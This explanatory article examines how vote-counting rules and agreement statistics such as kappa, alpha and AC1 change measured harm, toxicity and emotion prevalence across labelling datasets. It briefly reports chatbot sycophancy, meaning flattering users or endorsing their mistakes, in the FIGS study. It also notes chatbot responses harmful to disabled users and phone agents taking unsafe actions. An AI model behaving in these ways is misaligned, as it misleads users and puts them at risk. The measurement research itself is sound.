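*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three language models for harms to disabled people, using 175 prompts. Some prompts were hostile, but 81 were everyday requests, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Suggesting that the person touch the hot pan would be a harmful answer. Two raters from a group of four, all with experience of disability, labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. A fifth rater, an expert in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), then labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe.

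| Responses counted | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok-3 | Phi-4 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 382 on which both raters agreed | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| All 525, after adjudication | 32.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 23.6% |

The harm rate rose by about a third because disputed responses were labelled harmful much more often than agreed ones. The fifth rater called 40% of the disputed responses harmful, compared with 17.5% of those on which the first two raters agreed. Leaving out disputed responses to clean the data set would have removed nearly half of the responses that ended up with a harmful label.

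Prevalence under simpler rules can be calculated from the same figures. Both raters called 67 responses harmful, which is 17.5% of the 382 they agreed on. If a harmful label required both votes, prevalence over all 525 responses would be 12.8%. If one vote were enough, the 143 disputed responses would also count as harmful, and prevalence would be 40.0%. The published figure, reached through adjudication, falls between these two rates.

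The ranking of the models changed less than their rates. Llama 4 Maverick was worst and Phi-4 best either way, with a gap of about 16 percentage points. But Llama's rate was about 2.6 times Phi-4's on the agreed responses and exactly twice Phi-4's after adjudication. A claim that one model is "2.6 times as harmful" as another can therefore depend on how split votes are treated.

The effect of adjudication also varied by subject. For prompts about vision, the harm rate fell slightly, from 38.2% on agreed responses to 37.3% on all responses. For prompts about neurodiversity and learning, it rose from 12.8% to 17.5%. As a result, vision looks about twice as hazardous as neurodiversity and learning when all responses are counted, rather than three times as hazardous.

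### Five raters listening to recordings

The fullest comparison of 1-of-5 and 3-of-5 thresholds comes from outside safety labelling. Martín-Morató and Mesaros had five students listen to each of 3,930 ten-second recordings from airports, public squares and parks, and tick the sounds they heard on a list of ten. They counted how many recordings were labelled with each sound under the any-rater rule, the majority rule and MACE, a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability and weights their labels accordingly.

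| Sound | Any rater (1-of-5) | Majority (3-of-5) | MACE | Drop from any rater to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults talking | 3,168 | 2,401 | 2,983 | 24% |
| Footsteps | 2,560 | 859 | 1,969 | 66% |
| Traffic noise | 2,418 | 680 | 1,713 | 72% |
| Children's voices | 1,467 | 513 | 1,046 | 65% |
| Birds singing | 1,332 | 672 | 1,035 | 50% |
| Music | 306 | 106 | 212 | 65% |
| Announcement (speech) | 273 | 73 | 148 | 73% |
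| Dog barking | 177 | 42 | 108 | 76% |
| Siren | 177 | 38 | 99 | 79% |
| Announcement (jingle) | 116 | 8 | 38 | 93% |

The three rarest sounds lose at least three quarters of their recordings, while the most common sound loses a quarter. Traffic noise loses 72%, though it is over 20 times as common as the jingle under the any-rater rule.

For every sound, MACE gave a count between the other two and well above the majority count. It estimated that one or two reliable listeners were often right when the others had not ticked the box. Martín-Morató and Mesaros had no correct answers to check this against, so the MACE counts can't show which rule is more accurate.

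The answer format may have widened the gap. The students ticked the sounds they heard but never had to mark a sound as absent, so an empty box could mean that a student heard no dog or wasn't listening for one. Missed sounds lower the majority count much more than the any-rater count. Safety raters who work through a checklist of harms can also leave a box empty because they weren't looking for that harm.

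### Toxic comments and tweets

Researchers collected votes on human-written text long before they did so for chatbots, and some reported the counts under several rules. In Leite and colleagues' data set of 21,000 Brazilian tweets, three raters from a pool of 42 volunteers read each tweet. Leite and colleagues adopted the any-rater rule but also reported the counts under the rules they rejected.

| Label | At least one rater | At least two | All three |
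|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (any category) | 9,255 | 4,424 | 1,490 |
| Obscene | 6,652 | 2,403 | 612 |
| Insult | 4,385 | 1,869 | 517 |
| Misogyny | 463 | 133 | 29 |
| LGBTQ+phobia | 344 | 176 | 74 |
| Xenophobia | 151 | 42 | 15 |
| Racism | 138 | 33 | 6 |

The share of toxic tweets is 44% under the any-rater rule, 21% under the majority rule and 7% under unanimity. The number of tweets labelled racist falls faster, from 138 to 33 and then 6. LGBTQ+phobia is also rare, but its count falls slightly less steeply than that of the overall toxic label. Leite and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+phobic tweets may have a more distinctive vocabulary, which would make them easier to recognise.

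The last column also shows that measured prevalence depends on whether a project combines categories before or after it counts votes. The six categories have 1,253 unanimous labels in total, fewer than the 1,490 unanimously toxic tweets. All three raters must therefore have judged at least 237 tweets toxic without all choosing the same category.

The percentages come from a data set that Leite and colleagues designed to include abuse. They found 60% of the tweets by searching for terms likely to appear in toxic posts, and the rest by collecting tweets that mentioned any of about 50 prominent people who attract abuse. A random sample of Brazilian tweets would presumably give lower rates under all three rules.

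In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They considered combining the ratings by taking either the highest or the median. These amount to the any-rater and majority rules, because the highest rating reaches a given level if at least one rater chose that level or above, and the median reaches it if at least three did.

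The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, so 47% were at least slightly toxic by that measure. All five raters agreed on only 28% of that 53%, so about 15% of all comments drew no toxic rating from anybody. The other 85% would count as at least slightly toxic under the any-rater rule. The difference is far greater at the top of the scale. Only 1% of comments had a median rating of "extremely toxic", whereas comments' highest ratings were spread fairly evenly over the five levels. Kumar and colleagues chose the median because a high maximum often came from a single outlier.

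Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement among raters on 85% of comments, but that figure includes disagreement about how toxic a comment is. On a five-point scale, four ratings of "slightly toxic" and one of "moderately toxic" count as disagreement, though all five raters agree that the comment is toxic. The study also deliberately favoured contentious comments. It scored comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and took more of them from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most. Comments scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 made up 20% of the final set, and those scoring below 0.1, which are mostly harmless, made up 5%.

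Civil Comments, a much larger collection, records the vote share for each comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with 1,804,875 comments, 8.00% of them toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten people rated each comment, though more than 100 rated some, and that the score is the fraction who gave a positive answer.

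Researchers who need a yes/no label have to choose a cut-off. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) counts a comment as toxic if its score is 0.5 or more. With ten raters, five votes are enough, so a tie counts as toxic and the rule is slightly looser than a majority rule. A cut-off on the vote share means much the same for ten raters as for a hundred, unlike an any-rater rule.

The choice of comments can affect measured prevalence as much as the cut-off does. Borkan and colleagues report that 28.38% of the comments that mention homosexual people were toxic, about three and a half times the rate for the whole collection.

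*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports how raters voted on whether tweets were offensive. They unanimously found 34.12% of the tweets inoffensive, so the other 65.88% had at least one vote for offensive. By majority vote, 31% were offensive, and by unanimous vote only 8.05%. The researchers had used a group of classifiers to choose a sample that was half offensive and half not, so majority vote labelled far fewer tweets offensive than the classifiers did.

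### A rule that reverses split votes

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared majority voting with what they call minority aggregation, which gives each post the label that the fewest raters chose. Minority aggregation can give a different label from an any-rater rule, though its name suggests they are the same. If two of five raters call a post sexist, both minority aggregation and an any-rater rule label it sexist. If four of five do, the any-rater rule still labels it sexist, but minority aggregation labels it not sexist because only one rater chose that label.

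In a collection of tweets with five raters each, 31.46% of the test posts were sexist by majority vote and 34.32% by minority aggregation, which reverses the majority label whenever the raters disagree. All five raters agreed on only 66% of posts in the collection, so the two rules label about a third of the posts differently. Prevalence changed little because the reversals went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

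The difference grew when Pandya and colleagues trained classifiers on the two sets of labels. The BERT classifier marked 31.46% of test posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 43.37% after training on minority labels. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28.29% and 48.57%.

They also studied a collection with three raters per post and 11 detailed categories of sexism. Five are subtle or easy to overlook, such as backhanded compliments and condescending explanations. Together, these five accounted for 26.13% of labels under minority aggregation, 10.88% under majority vote and 12.02% when an expert decided. The minority label often comes from one rater who either saw something more specific than the other two did or misread the post.

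### Changes of threshold and changes of rater

Lowering the vote threshold can only add items to the positive class. All 2,401 recordings in which at least three students heard adults talking are among the 3,168 in which at least one did. Anyone with the votes can calculate the effect exactly, without new ratings. The gaps in prevalence in the audio data, the Brazilian tweets and the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues all come from applying different thresholds to the same votes.

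New raters can move labels in both directions. In DICES, a lower threshold for the crowd might shrink the 30% of conversations that only the expert called unsafe. It couldn't remove any of the 4% that only the crowd called unsafe, and it would probably add to them. Because the crowd flagged some conversations that the expert didn't, the expert wasn't just applying a laxer version of the crowd's rule. The expert labels for sexism likewise raised the share of threats from 0.92% to 1.75% and lowered the share of dehumanising posts from 6.54% to 5.69%.

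The effect of bringing in experts varies widely between projects. The majority and the expert agreed 96.64% of the time on whether a post was sexist, compared with 66% on safety in DICES. Part of that difference may come from the procedure, because if experts ruled only on posts that had split the raters, they were automatically counted as agreeing with the majority on all the others.

The rise from 17.5% to 23.6% in DisaBench mixes several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of a lower threshold. The fifth rater had a different background from the first two, and the responses that this person judged entered the total for the first time. The move from 12.8% to 40.0% uses only the original votes, so it does measure the effect of lowering the threshold.

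| Data | Raters per item | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín-Morató and Mesaros, adults talking | 5 | Threshold: 1-of-5 to 3-of-5 | 3,168 to 2,401 recordings |
| Martín-Morató and Mesaros, jingle | 5 | Threshold: 1-of-5 to 3-of-5 | 116 to 8 recordings |
| Leite and colleagues, toxic | 3 | Threshold: 1-of-3 to 2-of-3 | 9,255 to 4,424 tweets |
| Leite and colleagues, racism | 3 | Threshold: 1-of-3 to 2-of-3 | 138 to 33 tweets |
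| Aroyo and colleagues, unsafe | 104, plus experts | Rater pool: crowd majority to expert | Different label on 34% of conversations |
| Pandya and colleagues, subtle sexism | 3, plus an expert | Rater pool: majority to expert | 10.88% to 12.02% of labels |
| Pandya and colleagues, sexist | 5 | Split votes reversed | 31.46% to 34.32% of posts |
| Kim and colleagues, harmful | 2, plus an adjudicator | Rater pool, and which responses count | 17.5% to 23.6% of responses |

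## Which items raters disagree on, and why

Moving from the any-rater rule to a 3-of-5 majority changes the label only of items with one or two votes. With three raters, moving to a majority changes only items with a single vote, and there can be many of these. Of the 9,255 Brazilian tweets that at least one of three raters called toxic, 4,831, or more than half, had exactly one vote.

A single vote out of five is weak evidence of how the wider pool would vote. The chance that exactly one of five raters marks an item is 20% if 5% of the pool would mark it, and 26% if 40% would.

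A split vote can have at least four causes. Raters may understand an item the same way but draw the line between present and absent in different places. The item may be ambiguous, so that raters judge different readings of it. A rater may misread the item or click the wrong box. Or a rater may have no settled view and answer differently on another day. The votes look the same in every case, but showing the same raters the item again would help to distinguish the causes.

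| Cause | The same raters see the item again | New raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Different lines | They repeat their answers | They split, with the stricter raters marking it |
| Ambiguous item | They may repeat their answers or notice the other reading | They split, whether strict or lenient |
| Slip | The rater who slipped usually corrects it | Nearly all agree |
| Inconsistent rater | Some answers change | The result depends on how settled their own answers are |

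### The line between hateful and offensive

In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, three paid raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that the raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), no rater chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

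The raters are unanimous on all 405 of these posts if the question is whether a post is hateful or offensive, but split on every one if the question is only whether it is hate speech. The other 545 posts each had at least one "normal" vote, so the raters would be split on those even under the broader question.

The share at this boundary is somewhat higher than an even spread would give. Three labels make three pairs, so each pair would account for at most a third of the disagreement if it were spread evenly. The researchers also report that raters disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones. Some of that difference is expected because "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so raters who disagree with it can choose a label on either side.

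The words that raters highlighted give some evidence about why they disagree. For each pair of raters who labelled one of the 405 posts, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. A score of 1 means identical highlights and 0 means no overlap. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% scored at least 0.3. These pairs averaged 0.586, which is not significantly different from the 0.568 average for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

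This suggests that raters disagreed more because they applied different standards than because they were careless. Someone who skims a post will tend to highlight different words from someone who reads it properly, so carelessness should have reduced the overlap between the words highlighted by raters who chose different labels. The overlap is weaker evidence against other kinds of mistake. A rater who understood the post but clicked the wrong label would still highlight the right words, and even a hurried reader will notice a slur in a short post.

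A classifier's results also count against slips as the main cause. The researchers trained a language model on the majority labels, and it matched the majority on 80.1% of the unanimous test posts but only 59.5% of the 405 split posts. If most splits came from one rater's slip, the other two raters would usually be right, and the model should have matched them almost as often as it did on unanimous posts. Its poor result suggests that the majority label often depended on which three people read the post, although posts near a boundary may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

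With only three raters per post, a split vote can't show whether the wider pool is evenly divided or mostly agrees. On a yes-or-no question, three random raters will split 75% of the time if the pool is evenly divided, and still 27% of the time if only one person in ten would dissent. HateXplain also has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* can't show whether the stricter raters shared a culture or simply differed as individuals.

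### One rater with a low threshold

Sometimes most of the split votes come from one person. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked psychology professors and doctoral students whether passages from news articles and Reddit expressed stigma about conditions such as schizophrenia. In one round, a new rater and two returning raters read the same 150 texts. The new rater marked 66.7% of them as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. All three agreed on 39% of texts, down from 62% in the previous round, even though the team had just added an explicit decision rule to the guidelines.

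Most of the votes can be reconstructed from the published agreement figures. Between them, the two returning raters marked 64 texts, or 42.7%. Adding the new rater raises the any-rater share to between 71% and 73%, while the 2-of-3 share is between 37% and 41%. Between 45 and 54 texts had exactly one vote, and at least five in six of those votes came from the new rater. Most of the gap between the two prevalence figures therefore comes from one rater, though someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the texts were unusually contentious.

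The new rater also marked at least 55 of the 64 texts that the others had marked, as one would expect from someone with a similar view of stigma and a lower threshold. The two returning raters marked similar numbers of texts, 45 and 37, but had only 18 in common. If they had differed only slightly in threshold, nearly all of the 37 would have been among the 45. Raters with similar flag rates can therefore disagree widely about which items deserve the label.

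The same two kinds of difference appear among the raters of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) compared 76 of these raters with others who had read the same comments. Half of the 76 gave between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more labels per comment than the others, but one gave nearly two extra labels per comment. Some raters also often combined one pair of similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, but kept another pair apart, and this pattern held after allowing for how many labels they used overall.

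### One point on a severity scale

Raters can also broadly agree on how serious a problem is and still disagree on the yes-or-no label. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or endorse their mistakes. Three people scored 50 conversations from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass and higher scores are increasingly serious failures. Pairs of raters gave the same score a little over half the time, but were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases.

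As in the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, raters here can choose different scores and still agree on the yes-or-no label. Two raters disagree on the label only if one gives a 1 and the other gives a higher score. The overall agreement figures don't show how often that happened.

Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether a response should get a 1 or a 2. Under the scoring rubric, a single clause of mild praise can be enough for a 2, but mild praise around advice that is just as useful without it gets a 1.

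Many failures were close to this line. When an automated judge applied the rubric to eight chatbots, about two thirds of their failures scored 2. After the researchers instructed the chatbots to prioritise accuracy, failures became much less common, and 93% of those that remained scored 2. As a chatbot improves, raters may therefore be likely to split on a growing share of its remaining failures. The ratio of the any-rater rate to the majority rate would then rise, even as both rates fell.

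### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

Raters' labels can vary with their background. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three raters belonged to the group the post was about and three did not. All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group. The labels from members and outsiders differed on 27.5% of posts.

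When outsiders and members disagreed, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to equally common in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

One argument for the any-rater rule is that it protects minorities whose members notice harm that others overlook. The results for posts about Asian people support that argument. For posts about women or LGBTQ+ people, though, a lower threshold could add many posts that only outsiders consider toxic. Neither rule helps if none of the raters belong to the group. If a group makes up 6% of the pool, 73% of randomly chosen panels of five will include no one from it.

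The question was about the effect on the targeted group, so its members have a stronger claim to be right than outsiders do, and Suvarna and colleagues use the members' labels as the reference. Membership would matter less if the question were whether a post broke a written policy. Even on the original question, three members can't represent the views of a whole group.

### Items with more than one reasonable reading

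In the stigma study, one Reddit post explained that people with borderline personality disorder have intense emotional swings and lash out at those closest to them. One reader may see this as a sympathetic account of a painful condition, and another as a claim that people with the disorder endanger their families. Baes and colleagues describe the post as a difficult threshold case, and their final label was "no stigma". Whether a rater marks it could depend on both how they read the post and how readily they label posts as stigmatizing.

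Such cases may be common in material about hate and abuse. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, each shown in its original conversation. They report that apparent disagreements often reflected different but defensible readings. A project that drops ambiguous items to raise its agreement score also loses many of the items whose label depends on the counting rule.

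Raters sometimes disagree because a post is ambiguous without its context, but adding context doesn't always reduce disagreement. In one part of the study, *ModelCitizens* used a language model to write a comment before and after each post. The added conversation reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups. Context can make clear what a speaker meant, but it also gives raters more to interpret.

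### Slips, changed answers and empty boxes

Having the same person judge the same item twice helps separate a slip from a settled view. In PRISM, a collection in which people score chatbot responses, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 44 cases where the same rater's scores for identical responses to identical prompts differed by at least 15 points.

They attributed four of the 44 cases to mistakes in carrying out the task. In one, the chatbot had repeated the user's message, and the rater scored this 47 once and 1 another time. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, such as one who scored the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to involve opinions formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

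These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and a careless click can look much like a lack of opinion. The researchers also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how often raters change their answers.

A second collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often raters are inconsistent with themselves. Its raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. No rater saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and compared the scores a rater gave to each version. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

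Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters tended to lower the scores as well as add random noise.

Removing any group of raters will reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the link between consistency and high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a project would probably have to repeat some items to identify inconsistent raters.

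One round of votes isn't enough to tell whether raters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. Suppose that, on average, 40% of votes on an item are positive. It could be that 40% of raters would always mark the item and the rest never would, or that every rater would mark it 40% of the time. Five randomly chosen raters would produce the same distribution of votes either way. If each rater judged the item again, all of them would repeat their answer in the first case, but on average only 52% would in the second.

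A missing answer can look like a "no", as with the unticked boxes in the sound recordings. Öhman and colleagues studied emotion labels for 1,677 passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three raters had labelled only 184 of them. Counting only those passages raised that rater's measured agreement with the others about fivefold. The other two raters also agreed more on those passages than on the whole book, so the missing labels may not explain all of the increase.

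### Whether borderline items get less agreement

If raters often disagree because they draw the line in different places, they should agree less on borderline items than on typical ones. This is hard to test when a study uses disagreement to decide which items are borderline. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement separately for representative and borderline cases.

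One study tested AI agents that operate a phone, at moments when the next action could cause harm. For example, an agent asked to download a song might reach a screen that requires a paid subscription. Two professionals familiar with mobile apps independently labelled the agent's next action as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful.

| Cases | Number | Agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
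|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 (0.685 to 0.866) |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 (0.570 to 0.910) |

The raters agreed on 34 of the 40 borderline cases, only slightly fewer than the 34.4 expected at the rate for representative cases. Kappa was also slightly lower, but the intervals overlap almost completely.

Forty cases are too few to rule out a real difference. Agreement on 34 of 40 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 71% to 93%, so borderline cases could still be much harder.

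The small gap may also be real. The two raters did similar jobs and had a written protocol that set out what an agent may do without asking the user. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines produced high agreement even on contentious posts. A case can also be borderline in one respect and easy in another. For example, a tap near the edge of a button might be hard for an automatic scorer to classify but obvious to a person. A developer who asks for extra votes only on items that look borderline may therefore miss many of the items raters disagree on.

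### What a lone vote may mean

If a task has a right answer and only one of five raters marks a response as harmful, either the other four missed a real harm or that rater raised a false alarm. Which is more likely depends heavily on how common harmful responses are. In the earlier example, each rater marks 60% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| True prevalence | Truly harmful among items with one vote of five | Truly harmful among items with two votes of five |
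|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 38% |
| 20% | 17% | 94% |

When 1% of responses are harmful, the majority rule misses 317 of every 1,000 harmful ones. Of those, 230 have two votes, 77 have one and 10 have none. Reviewing the responses with two votes would therefore catch most of the missed harms, and would require checking far fewer responses than reviewing every response with one vote.

These percentages treat all raters as equally reliable, but some votes deserve more weight than others. A lone vote is weak evidence of harm if it comes from someone who flags two thirds of all items. It deserves more weight if the question is whether a post would hurt a particular group and the vote comes from the only rater who belongs to that group.

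If the task asks for raters' own views, a lone vote may be a sincere objection that needs no correction.

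## What interrater correlation and kappa measure

GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled for emotion, comes with a bar chart of its 27 emotions. The length of each bar shows how many comments at least one rater labelled with that emotion, which is an any-rater count. The bar's colour shows how closely raters agreed on the emotion, which Demszky and colleagues measured with *interrater correlation*. This is one of several statistics that reduce all the votes in a data set to a single number. Many projects publish such a number as evidence of quality.

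### The correlation used in GoEmotions

Each comment has either three or five raters. The correlation for one emotion, such as gratitude, takes four steps:

1. Take one rater and all the comments that person read. Write 1 for each comment they marked as gratitude and 0 for each of the others.
2. For the same comments, work out the fraction of the other raters who chose gratitude.
3. Correlate the two lists. Demszky and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the values. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relationship.
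4. Do this for every rater and average the results.

Here is a small example with three raters and five comments:

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Rater A's marks are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the averages of B's and C's marks are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. The correlation between these lists is 0.76. Rater B gave the same marks as A, so B's correlation is also 0.76, and C's is 0.17. The interrater correlation is the average of the three, 0.56.

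In GoEmotions, interrater correlation ranges from 0.65 for gratitude down to 0.16 for grief. Emotions with telltale words tend to score highest. "Thanks" is a strong sign of gratitude, but few words are typical of grief or nervousness. Common emotions also tend to have higher correlations, but fear is fairly rare and has a correlation of 0.27, while annoyance is common and has only 0.19. Raters can therefore use a label often without agreeing on which comments it fits.

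Cohen's kappa is the two-rater version of the chance-corrected measure that Röttger and colleagues used. Demszky and colleagues preferred correlation to kappa because they found it easier to interpret and better suited to data in which varying numbers of raters read different comments. They cited Delgado and Tibau's *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (2019), but that paper is about scoring classifiers against known answers, not measuring agreement between people.

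GoEmotions also reports kappa, calculated from two ratings drawn at random for each comment. Across the 27 emotions, the two statistics have a correlation of 0.85, so they are broadly similar, but some emotions rank very differently on each. Remorse is seventh from the bottom by interrater correlation (0.18) and seventh from the top by kappa (0.36). Approval is sixth from the top by correlation (0.39) and seventh from the bottom by kappa (0.19). One possible reason is that the average correlation counts every rater equally, however few comments they read, while kappa pools everyone's votes.

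Interrater correlation also depends on how many raters each item has, because the average of several people's answers is steadier than one person's answer. If any two raters' answers have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.30, one rater's correlation with the average of two others is 0.37, and with the average of four others it is 0.44. A project with five raters per item would therefore report a higher correlation than one with three, even if its raters were no more consistent.

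The choice of categories affects agreement too. In pilot rounds, Demszky and colleagues dropped emotions that raters rarely chose or often disagreed about, including boredom, doubt and calmness. They acknowledge that this partly explains the agreement in the final data.

Before training a classifier, Demszky and colleagues removed every emotion label that only one rater had chosen, to reduce noise. This left 54,263 comments (94%) with at least one label, but only 17,763 (31%) had a label that three or more raters shared. The bars on the chart thus count labels that were not used to train the classifier. The public release keeps every vote, including votes on the 3,746 comments without a shared label, which Demszky and colleagues thought were probably difficult cases worth studying. The two versions are easy to confuse. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez,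 Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) describes the collection as 58,009 texts that keep only those on which at least two raters agree, but that total includes the 3,746 comments without a shared label.

### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If they answer at random, they will still agree on some items, and on most items if both nearly always answer "no". Several statistics correct for this by comparing the observed agreement, *A*, with a baseline, *E*:

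(A − E) / (1 − E)

The result is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if their agreement equals the baseline. The statistics differ in how they set the baseline. For yes/no labels, let *a* and *b* be the two raters' flag rates and *p* their average.

| Statistic | Baseline *E* |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) |

The baseline in Cohen's kappa is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own flag rate but marked items independently of the other. Fleiss' kappa bases its baseline on one pooled flag rate and works with more than two raters.

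Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For yes/no labels with no missing votes, the expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p) multiplied by M / (M − 1), where *M* is the total number of votes. In a large data set the multiplier is close to 1, so alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa (Menzner and Leidner, 2026, *Multi-Label Agreement*). Alpha's advantage is that it can handle missing votes, any number of raters, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). It would therefore have met one of the GoEmotions team's two objections to Cohen's kappa.

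AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Its inventor, Kilem Gwet, argues in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that raters classify easy items for good reasons and guess only on hard ones. When they guess on a yes/no question, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of all marks that are "yes". This estimate is highest when p is one half. Multiplying it by the 50% chance of agreement gives the baseline, 2p(1 − p). If nearly all marks are "no", the estimated rate of guessing is low and the correction for chance is small.

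### 98% agreement on a rare harm

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 responses. Both mark the same 2 as harmful, each marks another 10 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 978.

The two raters agree on 980 of 1,000 responses, or 98%. Each flags 1.2% of responses, so the agreement kappa expects by chance is 0.012² + 0.988², or 0.9763. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9763) / (1 − 0.9763), or about 0.16. Alpha is also 0.16. AC1 uses a chance baseline of only 0.0237, so it is 0.98.

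The two raters rarely mark the same response as harmful. Prevalence is 2.2% if one vote is enough for a harmful label and 0.2% if both votes are needed. The raters still agree on 98% of responses despite this elevenfold gap, because nearly all their agreement is on harmless responses. Two raters who each mark 1.2% of items as harmful must agree on at least 97.6% of all items, even if they never mark the same one.

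A more direct figure is *positive agreement*, the share of all "yes" marks that the other rater matched. The two raters made 24 "yes" marks, and 4 of those were on the two responses that both raters marked "yes", so positive agreement is 17%. Negative agreement, the same calculation for "no" marks, is 99%.

Kappa depends on how common the label is. If the same two raters had split on 20 responses but agreed that 490 were harmful and 490 harmless, percent agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. The raters would have confirmed 98% of each other's harmful labels, compared with 17% in the first case. A measure of how well they identify harm should separate the two cases, although researchers often call this effect the prevalence paradox and treat a low kappa for rare labels as a fault in the statistic.

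The earlier example, with raters who mark 60% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones, shows the effect with constant skill:

| True prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance that a second rater confirms a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.3% | 0.46 | 0.83 | 53% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 0.13 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 96.0% | 0.02 | 0.96 | 4% |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. As harm becomes rarer, mistaken marks on harmless responses make up a larger share of the positives, and kappa falls. Percent agreement and AC1 rise because the raters have more harmless responses to agree on. A low kappa on rare harms therefore shows that one rater's marks poorly predict another's in this collection, but not that the raters are worse than those in a project with a higher kappa.

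Kappa is also unstable when raters agree on few positives. If the two raters in the first example had agreed on one harmful response instead of two, with the same 20 splits, kappa would be 0.08. With three, it would be 0.22. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any agreement score, and for rare labels the interval may be very wide.

### Whether AC1 solves the problem

Some researchers prefer AC1 because it stays high when raters agree on most items. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of users' protests over the loss of the chatbot model GPT-4o, two people coded 1,482 posts for ten themes. They agreed on 94.9% of decisions on average. Average AC1 was 0.93, while kappa and alpha were both about 0.51. The paper relies mainly on AC1, on the grounds that kappa and alpha are too low for very rare themes. It also reports positive agreement,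 which lets readers check the rare themes directly.

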